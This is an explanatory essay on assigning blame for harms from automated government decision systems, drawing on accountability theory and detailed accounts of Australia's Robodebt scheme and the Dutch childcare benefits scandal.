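# Tracing blame for AI incidents across model provider, deployer and public agency

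## The layers between an AI model and a public decision

Public agencies, such as benefits offices, tax authorities and police forces, use automated systems to make decisions about people or to help staff make them. Some of these systems apply rules that programmers wrote. Others use machine learning, where a program learns its behaviour from example data. Newer ones may contain a general-purpose model, which one company trains for many tasks and other companies build into their products. When such a system harms someone, the cause may lie in the model, in the product around it, in the way staff used it or in the orders they worked under. Tracing blame means finding out which of these caused the harm and who has to put it right.

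Such an event is usually called an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The most influential comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. It counts any event, or series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, even indirectly. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment, or a breach of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights. A wrongly refused benefit probably fits best as a breach of rights. Some definitions also include near misses. The EU's AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident", which triggers a duty to report.

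Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count a failure that repeats. This matters a lot for public agencies, because ten thousand wrong letters caused by one fault could count as one incident or ten thousand. The OECD's definition of an incident covers only AI systems. Some of the worst public failures, including Australia's Robodebt debt-recovery scheme, involved systems that used simple arithmetic, so the term "incident" is more useful if it covers automated systems of any kind.

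### One refusal and the layers behind it

In an invented case, Maria applies for a housing benefit open to people with an income below 1,400 euros a month. She earns 1,150, and her sister has been lending her another 400 a month. The benefits office uses software that extracts the entries from bank statements and drafts a summary for the caseworker. The summary gives Maria's monthly income as 1,550, which includes her sister's loans. The caseworker, who has eight minutes per file, accepts the figure, and the office refuses her application.

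A model provider trained the general-purpose model that drafted the summary. A supplier built the benefits software and pays the provider for access to the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, and for public decisions this is often the agency. Within the agency, it helps to distinguish staff from leadership because they control very different things. Ministers are a further layer above both.

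| Layer | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training, its current version, the terms of access | Requests and answers on its own servers, if it keeps them; little about what they are for |
| Supplier | The instructions on what counts as income, the caseworker's screen, the testing | Its own instructions and test results; not the model's training |
| Agency staff | Whether to accept the summary, in eight minutes | Maria's file and the summary; not the instructions behind it |
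| Agency leadership | The purchase, the time limit, staff training, the handling of complaints | Totals of refusals, costs and complaints; seldom a single file |
| Ministers | The income rule, the budget, any savings target | What agency leadership reports to them |

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes arrangements like this one as supply chains in which several organisations, linked by flows of data, contribute to producing, deploying and using a system. Software companies used to give buyers a copy to run themselves. A provider of AI services typically runs the model on its own infrastructure and answers requests over a network, so it keeps control and can change or withdraw the service after the customer has come to depend on it. The customer may also be reselling the service. For example, universities bought exam-monitoring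 software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition.

Each organisation in the chain usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which it cannot see. *Position is Power* (2025) shows how close that horizon can be with the example of system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a language model's answers before a user types anything. Several organisations in a chain can each add a system prompt, and each sees only its own. Maria's supplier might have written that every regular incoming transfer counts as income, and the provider might have added instructions that made the problem worse, but the caseworker sees neither prompt.

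Model providers are a recent addition to the chain. In an older benefits system, programmers at the agency or a contractor turned the legal rules into code, and someone with access to that code could look up the rule that produced a refusal. That chain was shorter but not necessarily simple. Brown (2023) points out in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that even systems an organisation builds in-house often depend on a network of outside actors. It is hard to say how common each arrangement is. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on who supplies whom as relatively underdeveloped.

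### Four questions about responsibility

Asking who is responsible for Maria's refusal runs together four questions, and they can have different answers.

Nearly everyone involved contributed, in some sense, to Maria not getting the benefit. She would have got it if the summary had been correct, and the caseworker might have spotted the word "loan" beside the transfers if given twenty minutes instead of eight. There are formal measures of how much each party contributed, but a long list of causes does not show who did anything wrong.

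A party is at fault if it failed to do what it should have done. Suppose the supplier's tests had shown that the software often mistook family loans for income, but the supplier mentioned this only on page 60 of a manual. The supplier and the managers who bought the system without asking for the test results would look blameworthy, and the caseworker much less so.

The political scientist Mark Bovens treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an oversight committee. The actor has to explain itself, and the forum can question it, judge it and perhaps impose sanctions. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues build on Bovens and note that people may have to answer because of their position or their ability to explain, even if they did not directly cause the harm. The head of Maria's agency may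 well face a parliamentary committee over a prompt that nobody at the agency had ever read. Cobbe and colleagues think data protection law probably treats the customer of an AI service as the party mainly responsible and the provider as a subordinate acting on instructions, although the provider has far more control over the technology.

The agency must probably pay, since it owes Maria the missing benefit. Whether it can recover any of that money from the supplier depends on their contract and on liability law, and taxpayers may end up paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people frequently confuse responsibility with this kind of liability. In Maria's case the confusion would be harmful, because the agency could pay her in full and leave the software unchanged.

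### Many hands

Finding the people at fault is hard even inside one government department. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Two popular shortcuts work poorly. One is to blame whoever is at the top. Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for anyone else at fault often stops there. The other is to blame only the organisation, which treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all.

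Thompson suggests describing the failure more narrowly. Even if no one person caused "the wrongful refusals", a particular person may have decided to skip the test on family loans. He does not excuse officials for failing to foresee the exact mistake if mistakes of that sort are common enough for any competent official to expect them. Because the total harm can still exceed anything that the individuals did, he would also appoint named overseers in advance to monitor the organisation's structure and get it changed, so that someone can be held to account next time. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to blame individuals. Its report stated that "information was not shared" but did not identify whose job it had been to share it, which a reader would need to know to redesign the jobs involved.

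In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software and identified three more barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, explain what each barrier hides, and their account matches the four questions fairly well. Many hands obscure the causes. Talk of "bugs" obscures fault because it makes errors sound unavoidable. Machine learning strengthens this excuse, since any statistical model gets some cases wrong and a supplier can treat Maria's case as part of the expected error rate. Blaming the computer hides the people who ought to answer. Air Canada tried a version of this when it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected the argument (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The last barrier, ownership without liability, bears most directly on payment, because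 software companies keep their property rights while using the terms of service to disclaim the consequences.

Thompson's officials all worked for the same state, but the people in an AI supply chain work for separate companies, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that typically no one is in overall control. This undermines risk assessment, which requires knowing both how the model was made and where it will be used, because often nobody knows both. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why warnings fail to reach the user at the end of the chain. A company may keep a known risk confidential, or may not realise that it has created one. The risk may also come from how two components interact, in which case it appears only once the system is in use.

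### Whether learning machines leave nobody to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, went further and argued that in some cases nobody can justly be blamed. He reasons that people can fairly be held responsible only if they have control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible for what happens if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, so neither of them can predict what it will do. In one of his examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing an expensive missed meeting that the manufacturer could not have foreseen. Matthias concludes that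 society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

One reply is that control is not always necessary. Under strict liability, for instance, a company can owe compensation for harm it could not have prevented. This seems right about payment, but it doesn't settle who is at fault. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, has a better reply. People can decide to put a machine that nobody can fully predict into service without also deciding that nobody will be responsible for it. In her view, whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices, not on the technology's complexity.

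In public decisions, the choices that open a gap are mostly organisational, which is a more specific claim than Johnson makes. It is a judgement, since nobody has counted cases. An agency might sign a contract that gives it no access to the logs, for example, or never name anyone to own the system. Maria's software is also more predictable than the lift, because a language model in a product like this normally stays fixed until people decide to change it, either by releasing a new version at the provider or by rewriting its instructions at the supplier. Although nobody could have predicted the exact error in her summary, anyone could have predicted errors of that kind and tested for them. Nor does the problem of many hands depend on learning machines, which played no part in Thompson's 1980 description of it. Harm from the interaction of two components that are each sound on their own comes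 closest to the gap Matthias described, but even there somebody chose to combine them. The debate among philosophers has moved in a similar direction. *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) denies that AI creates a gap in culpability but accepts that it creates one in accountability.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure despite having had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Her leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Headlines blamed human error after operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer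 its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also ignored problems with clogging filters for weeks.

Maria's caseworker is in much the same position, formally making the final decision with very little information. The analogy has limits, since Elish draws on nuclear, aviation and self-driving car accidents, not office work. It also doesn't excuse everything. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, and a caseworker who skips over the word "loan" has made a real mistake, though not the main one.

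### When a failure is attributable

So blame may land nowhere, or on whoever stood closest. Whether an investigator can do better depends largely on arrangements that were in place before the harm. A failure is attributable when four conditions hold:

- Known parties. Maria, or a court hearing her case, can find out which supplier and which model provider stood behind the letter.
- Usable records. Somebody kept the summary, the model version and the instructions in force that day, and an investigator can obtain and understand them.
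- An assigned duty. A law, a contract or a job description made a particular party responsible for preventing this kind of harm.
- An enforceable remedy. Some court, regulator or other body can make that party pay, explain itself or fix the system.

One missing condition is enough to prevent accountability. Perfect logs are of little use if nobody had the job of testing for family loans, and a clear duty is of little use if the company that owed it is abroad and out of reach. The conditions also affect each other. Cobbe and colleagues point out that an organisation that does not know who it may have to answer to will not know which records to keep.

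Blame for a failure can be traceable and still unfair. If the agency's rulebook requires the caseworker to verify every figure in eight minutes, all four conditions may hold while the blame goes to the person least able to prevent the harm. It therefore matters who is given the duty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each actor contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that standard, most of the responsibility for Maria's refusal belongs to the supplier that knew about the error and the managers who set the time limit.

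## How legal warnings failed to stop Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that told hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients to repay benefits, often without evidence that they owed anything. It began with pilots in 2015, and the government dropped its central method, income averaging, in November 2019. The software did not use machine learning and no outside company chose the method, so the blame lies somewhere among two government departments, their leaders and their ministers. Officials advised before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the law, but their advice had no effect for five years.

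Two inquiries have traced what happened to the legal warnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, examined the whole scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

### How averaging created false debts

Australian law sets income support by what a person earns in each fortnight, so that help arrives when someone has little or no income. The tax office held only the total that each employer reported for a period of employment, and that period could be as vague as a whole financial year. The Royal Commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes how the scheme turned these totals into debts:

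1. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, obtained the employer's total from the tax office.
2. Its software compared the total with the income that the person had declared.
3. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation online.
4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the total, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the employer's period.
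5. Wherever the averaged income exceeded the limit for the full benefit, the software recorded an overpayment, and the department demanded the money.

In a simplified example, Leah earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no income. She declares all of this correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she earned nothing. If benefits fall by half of any fortnightly income above A$100, the software calculates that each of her 13 payments should have been (1,000 − 100) ÷ 2 = A$450 lower. It records a debt of 13 × 450 = A$5,850, although Leah owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would raise the demand to A$6,435.

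Leah could even have triggered the debt by correctly confirming that she earned A$26,000. People who logged on saw their employer's total and could confirm it, but nobody warned them that the department would then average the figure.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that such steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and particularly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

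Averaging was decades old, but before Robodebt officials used it only in limited circumstances. They treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and opened about 20,000 files a year. They contacted the person and used legal powers to get details from employers. Robodebt made averaging the default for an initial 866,857 possible overpayments and left recipients to disprove the result. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

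### How the warning dropped out before Cabinet

Human Services ran the payments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and legislation behind them. Compliance managers at Human Services developed the averaging idea in 2014. In July a Human Services lawyer raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. The director developing the idea told colleagues that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". In October Mark Withnell, the general manager above him, rebuked a colleague for sending figures to Social Services: "now we have given away control of it!"

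By December the team had calculated that averaging increased debts by about 13 per cent. A checklist attached to its draft proposal stated that the legal risk had been assessed and that no legislation was needed, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that any of the department's lawyers had been consulted.

Social Services had meanwhile sought internal advice. On 7 November 2014 a policy official there wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he could not see how anyone could defend the resulting debts in court. The department's lawyers replied on 18 December with a single, more cautious sentence, saying that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed either opinion to Human Services before Christmas. Two Social Services officials later testified that they had thought the idea laughable or so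 bad that they wanted to swear, but they had not told Human Services.

Scott Morrison, the new Minister for Social Services, had asked for ways to protect the integrity of the welfare system, and Human Services proposed income averaging, with estimated savings of A$1.2 billion. On 20 January 2015, Social Services objected in writing, telling Human Services that Social Services' lawyers had confirmed that the method did not accord with the law.

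Emails and testimony document the events of 22 January. At 1 pm Andrew Whitecross, a manager at Social Services, told Withnell by phone that averaging could flag a discrepancy but could not establish a debt without more information. According to Whitecross, Withnell did not dispute this but replied that Human Services lacked the staff to collect the information and that the savings would fall short if it left out the doubtful cases. At 3:38 pm an officer at Human Services drafted a request asking the department's lawyers whether averaging was permissible. The director told her to hold it, writing "I think we are very safe". At 4:27 pm Withnell sent his superior a revised attachment from which he had deleted all mention of the need for new legislation and of income smoothing, the department's term for averaging.

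Social Services put a sentence about legislation back into the brief, but softened its criticism after a deputy head of Human Services complained that it was too strong. The brief sent to ministers in February therefore warned that the law would have to change. Morrison signed it on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

By 3 March the warning was gone again, and the draft submission to Cabinet mentioned neither averaging nor legal risk. The draft stated that no legislation was necessary and, falsely, that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The number of planned reviews had not changed, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Cabinet's budget committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as one of 51 from the social services portfolio.

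The inquiries disagree somewhat about why Social Services let this through. The Royal Commission thought it not credible that anyone closely involved could have believed that averaging had been dropped from the plan. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell told two Social Services officials it had been dropped, knowing this was untrue, in order to mislead their department. Both could be partly right, since Withnell may have fooled some officials and not others. If the Anti-Corruption Commission is right, the department that raised the alarm was also a target of deception, which reduces its share of the blame for the Cabinet submission. The deception is a weaker excuse for the department's conduct in the years afterwards. In late 2015 and 2016, one of the two officials asked Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, whether the department should warn the minister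 that legislation might be necessary.

### What the Ombudsman received

In September 2016 Human Services began sending out 20,000 notices a week. By January 2017 the press had reported many demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry into the scheme, including its legality.

Social Services then obtained a second opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the government could act on averaged income "as a last resort". The lawyer cited no statute or case. The Royal Commission concluded that the opinion was wrong and that pressure on its author had influenced it. On 23 February 2017, Social Services sent the Ombudsman this opinion but not the 2014 one.

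The Ombudsman pressed for any earlier advice. On 1 March the department handed over the 2014 opinion and said that Human Services had since changed the process so that people could correct the figures, and that this removed the need for legislation. The plan had in fact included that opportunity from the beginning. The 2014 instructions to the lawyers would have shown this, but the department did not give them to the Ombudsman.

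The Ombudsman then had two contradictory legal opinions and a weak explanation, but decided not to question the system's legal basis in public. His April 2017 report, to which Human Services staff had contributed heavily, found that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers and officials cited it for years to rebut journalists, academics and a critical Senate committee. The inquiry probably did more harm than no inquiry would have, because it gave the government an independent endorsement based on misleading evidence. When the Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his next report.

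### Unpublished rulings and unfinished advice

People with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. Terry Carney, a long-serving tribunal member, ruled five times in 2017 that averaged income did not prove a debt, according to Pro Bono Australia. Human Services corrected those individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income.

Human Services could also have appealed to the tribunal's higher level, where a more senior panel would have considered the legal question. It was also supposed to refer decisions that raised significant legal errors to Social Services, whose head had a statutory duty to apply policy with due regard to relevant rulings. Human Services did not appeal, and it did not refer a case until mid-2018, after Carney had set out his criticisms in an article and another tribunal member had relied on it. The tribunal did not publish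 first-level decisions, so recipients could not see rulings that had helped others with the same problem.

Social Services responded by asking an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, for advice. In a draft delivered in August 2018, the firm concluded that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. Nobody acted on the draft or asked the firm to finalise it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that agencies either finalise a draft opinion within three months or record why they had not.

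Another warning came from PwC, which Human Services had hired in 2017 to help fix the scheme's operation. A witness told the Royal Commission that PwC's review had found "a lot of flaws", according to Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine*. The department paid the rest of the fee but never received the final report, and it remains unclear who decided this. The Royal Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had told a PwC employee not to provide it. When anti-corruption investigators later demanded PwC's records of any such instruction, none of the eight documents they received recorded one.

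Private debt collectors pursued people who had not responded to the department, and many recipients first learned of their debt from a collector. The collectors added to the distress, but they had no part in calculating the debts. Most of the fault lay with the department for passing on debts it had not verified. The Royal Commission recommended that the department give people a proper chance to challenge a debt before referring it to collectors. Victoria Legal Aid argues that the government should not outsource debt collection at all.

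Court cases finally ended income averaging. In March 2019, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt of Madeleine Masterton, who had sued in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated her debt to zero, hoping that the case would end without a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, for an opinion. He concluded in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings. The government settled a second case, Amato, on terms that included a court declaration to the same effect. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

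### The six referrals

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It blamed both the officials who hid the legal problem and the political climate that made them eager to deliver savings. In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) places major responsibility for the illegality on the heads of the in-house legal teams, who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and on senior leaders who did not press for advice. He argues that this silence let ministers maintain that the scheme was sound. His argument seems fair for the later years but less so for February 2015, when the minister had a signed brief.

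A sealed chapter of the report contained findings against six people. The public learned the details of those findings only in March 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission published them with its own conclusions.

| Person and post at the time | Royal Commission's sealed finding | Anti-corruption finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet submission hid averaging and the legal problem, and helped to word it | Serious corrupt conduct: misled Social Services in 2015 |
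| Serena Wilson, deputy head, Social Services | Knowingly took part in conduct that was meant to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect | Serious corrupt conduct: misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | The same as for Wilson | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
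| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet, and acted to keep the illegality from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Understood that the plan used averaging, despite a legal warning; may have known that the submission was misleading or avoided asking | No corrupt conduct |

"Corrupt conduct" in the Australian statute includes dishonest performance of public duties and breach of public trust, even without a bribe. The investigators had to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that it had occurred, and Australian law calls for stronger evidence for graver allegations. Being careless, incurious or wrong about the law would not amount to corrupt conduct, so an official found not to have engaged in it may still have been seriously at fault.

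In a statement quoted in AAP's *Grossly disappointing*, Morrison welcomed the conclusion that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, especially on technical matters, and said he had followed that advice. A minister who read in February 2015 that legislation was necessary and in March that it was not might reasonably have assumed that officials had solved the problem. The Royal Commission thought that Morrison should have checked, and noted that he took no step to ensure that the departments did the legislative work he had approved.

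The ruling on Withnell probably also affects the allegations about Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that even Withnell, who disguised the averaging, had intended to mislead Cabinet, because two colleagues might have persuaded him by then that the scheme needed no legislation. If he may have believed this, it is harder to show that Campbell or Morrison knew Cabinet was being misinformed. The document search found no written instruction relating to the PwC allegation against Campbell.

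The Royal Commission made almost identical findings about Halbert and Wilson. The most visible difference between their cases is that Wilson admitted to the investigators that she had probably left the 2014 opinion out of the first reply to the Ombudsman. The case against Musolino depended on showing that she kept quiet because she expected executives not to want the advice, and documents alone seldom settle a question of motive.

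Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. Witnesses before the anti-corruption body must answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against them. Withnell had admitted that he wrote the changes that disguised averaging and that he always knew the scheme would use it. The investigators thought that without that testimony, a jury would have reasonable doubt about his role and state of mind. They reached a similar conclusion about Wilson and referred neither of them to prosecutors.

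Critics found this unsatisfying. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* accepts that compulsion brought out the truth but finds no clear consequence for the two officials beyond damage to their reputations. Michael West Media objects to the private hearings and suggests the Royal Commission might have done better to refer the six directly to prosecutors. Direct referral probably would not have worked for Withnell and Wilson, because prosecutors would not have had the admissions either, although a police investigation might have turned up other evidence.

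The complaint about delay is stronger. In April 2024 the anti-corruption body decided not to investigate, essentially because it thought an investigation would not add value in the public interest (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). Its Inspector then found that the Commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an independent former judge reversed the decision. The admissions that followed suggest that the body was wrong about the value of investigating.

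### Why tracing the blame took so long

The findings about individuals came more than eleven years after the first written advice against averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme began only in August 2022, after voters had elected a party that had promised a royal commission. It issued 380 compulsory notices, received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Investigators had unusually good material, including successive drafts and timestamped emails through which a single deleted phrase can still be traced. Anti-corruption investigators later requested documents too, but received mostly duplicates. Most of what they added came from compulsory questioning.

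Of the four conditions for an attributable failure, known parties was the easiest to meet. Everyone knew which departments ran the scheme, although it took an inquiry to identify who made particular decisions. Usable records existed throughout, but they were unavailable when they could have prevented harm. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, Cabinet saw none of the legal advice, and the Ombudsman saw a misleading selection of it.

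The two departments also had duties, mostly on paper. In October 2014 their heads had signed an agreement that promised a shared approach to advice and comprehensive management of risk. But nobody had the specific job of keeping the legal advice attached to the proposal as it moved between departments and up to Cabinet. The Royal Commission recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the point, and that officials have a statutory duty to assist the Ombudsman.

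Of the conditions, an enforceable remedy was the weakest. Until 2019, a recipient could get their own debt cancelled, but neither the tribunal's rulings nor the Ombudsman's inquiry stopped the department from averaging other people's income. Remedies against individual officials are still weak. The Royal Commission recommended powers to make disciplinary declarations against former public servants, and the two people found to have acted corruptly had retired before the findings came out.

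## How responsibility was divided in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax office made parents repay childcare benefits in full over small mistakes, and treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters. As in Robodebt, most of the accusations were wrong. But the Dutch tax office also used machine learning to choose which applications to check, and the highest court for benefit disputes upheld its demands for full repayment until 2019. Both facts make it harder to separate the harm done by the software from that done by the law and the people applying it.

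Nobody knows exactly how many families suffered. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) cites a government figure of 42,000 parents who had come forward as victims by June 2021, but these were claims, not confirmed cases. The dates of the scandal also depend on how it is defined. The benefit began in 2005. The House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), focuses on 2013 to November 2019, but its review of court rulings on the harshest rule goes back to 2010.

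### How the risk classification model worked

The tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount after the year has ended. Staff cannot examine every application before the first payment, so from 2013 the tax office used a "risk classification model" to choose the ones they should look at. The fullest description comes from the Dutch data protection regulator's investigation of July 2020, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model worked roughly as follows:

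1. The tax office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. Training produced a scorecard, which gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare.
3. Each month the software scored all new applications and changes against the scorecard. The result was a number between 0 and 1, with 1 the highest risk.
4. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores. An employee described these as the top 100. The tax office's written account was that staff reviewed in principle everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below it.

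A high score meant that an application resembled earlier ones that contained errors. Many errors are honest mistakes, so the score did not measure fraud.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the risk score, but could not produce a high score alone. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch. Nationality has some bearing on the benefit, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. Foreign applicants with valid residence permits therefore got extra risk points for a characteristic that did not affect their entitlement. The regulator pointed out that the tax office could have combined nationality with residence status, which would have predicted entitlement better and singled out fewer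 people.

Scorecards show the indicator in use from March 2016 until October 2018. The tax office said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the regulator could not confirm this because the office had not documented the earlier training rounds. The tax office dropped the indicator because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had objected to it.

Staff who reviewed applications could not see which indicators had produced a score. Amnesty calls the model a black box for this reason, and for reviewers and parents it was one. The people who maintained the model could see the indicators, because the scorecard listed each one with its points. The regulator obtained eight scorecards from 2016 to 2019, and the first six listed nationality. So although the model learned from data, it did not create the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias feared.

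When the model selected an application for review, the direct effects were limited. The tax office could withhold the new payment during the review, and it usually asked the parent for documents. If the reviewer approved the application, the tax office paid the amount it had withheld. The score did not set the size of a debt or determine whether a parent in debt could get a payment plan. Because a person reviewed each selected application, the regulator concluded that EU restrictions on fully automated decisions did not apply, though a later EU court ruling on credit scores makes that conclusion less certain.

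### Three other ways of singling people out

Accounts of the scandal often merge the model with other practices that did not depend on it.

| Practice | How the tax office chose people | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | A score based on several dozen indicators | Data protection regulator |
| Group investigations | A tip about a childcare organisation, followed by checks on the parents who used it | National Ombudsman, parliament, and the regulator on the use of nationality |
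| Searches by nationality | A database query for every applicant of one nationality | Data protection regulator |
| Fraud blacklist | Suspicions that staff entered in a register | Data protection regulator, in a separate case |

The group investigations probably come closest to the popular image of the scandal. In 2013 the tax office set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue people who organised large-scale benefit fraud, often thought to be the owners of childminding agencies. In practice, the House of Representatives committee found, the tax office stopped benefits for an agency's customers all at once, sometimes without warning, before investigating the parents individually. Officials called this the 80/20 approach, and it meant accepting the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised one such case, CAF 11, which had affected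 232 families.

The tax office told the regulator that the team sometimes looked up risk scores to add detail to a tip but never used the model to choose its cases. The tax office had misled the regulator before. In July 2017 it said that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. It corrected this only in April 2019.

Staff also selected people by nationality without any model. In January 2014 they followed up a tip that 120 to 150 people had filed false tax deductions from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. They searched for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, and found 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish why a tip about at most 150 people led to such a large search. The tax office's own analysis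 found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month later staff ran the same search for Bulgarians and found 363 applicants. Both searches included Dutch citizens who also held Ghanaian or Bulgarian nationality, whom the model would have treated as Dutch.

The blacklist was a register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which the tax office used for much more than childcare benefit. The regulator fined the finance minister €3.7 million over it in 2022.

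### How a small mistake became a large debt

A flag or a tip led to financial ruin because of how the tax office responded when it found an error. Suppose Samira, a parent on a low income, has childcare costs of €10,000 a year. The state covers 90 per cent, so she receives €9,000 and has to pay the remaining €1,000 herself, but she pays only €800.

A proportionate approach would base the benefit on the €9,800 that she and the state paid. Ninety per cent of that is €8,820, so she would owe €180. The tax office instead held that a parent who had not paid the full personal contribution had no right to any benefit for the year. It set the benefit at zero and demanded all €9,000 back. If she had made the same mistake four years running, she would owe €36,000. Until 2011 the tax office's computer systems allowed it to check claims only afterwards, sometimes five years later, so debts for several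 years were quite possible.

This all-or-nothing approach hit poor families hardest, because the state reimbursed up to 96 per cent of costs for the lowest incomes and about a third for the highest. A wealthy parent with the same costs who made the same mistake as Samira would have had to repay about €3,300.

The tax office then refused a payment plan. A parent in debt could normally ask for a plan that matched what they could afford, but not if the tax office thought they had acted with "malice or gross negligence". Amnesty International reports that the tax office automatically applied this label to any parent it regarded as a fraudster who owed more than €3,000, to get through thousands of requests faster. This rule and the all-or-nothing approach made each other worse. Samira's real overpayment was €180, far below the threshold, but she was left with a debt of three times the threshold,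 which then counted as evidence of her bad intentions.

Without a personal repayment plan, she had to repay the debt in 24 monthly instalments of €375. If parents failed to pay, the tax office could seize their cars and force the sale of their homes. Amnesty lists evictions, unemployment, illness and divorce among the consequences.

Officials were also under financial pressure to be harsh. In 2013 the tax office received €25 million for extra checks on benefits, on condition that it recouped this sum every year by cutting wrongly awarded benefits. It ran its benefits department on that basis until 2019.

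In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on draft laws, recommended adding a hardship clause to the draft benefits law that would let the tax office depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, essentially because the tax office had to process benefits mechanically and exceptions would slow it down. Parliament considered adding the clause anyway but passed the law without it.

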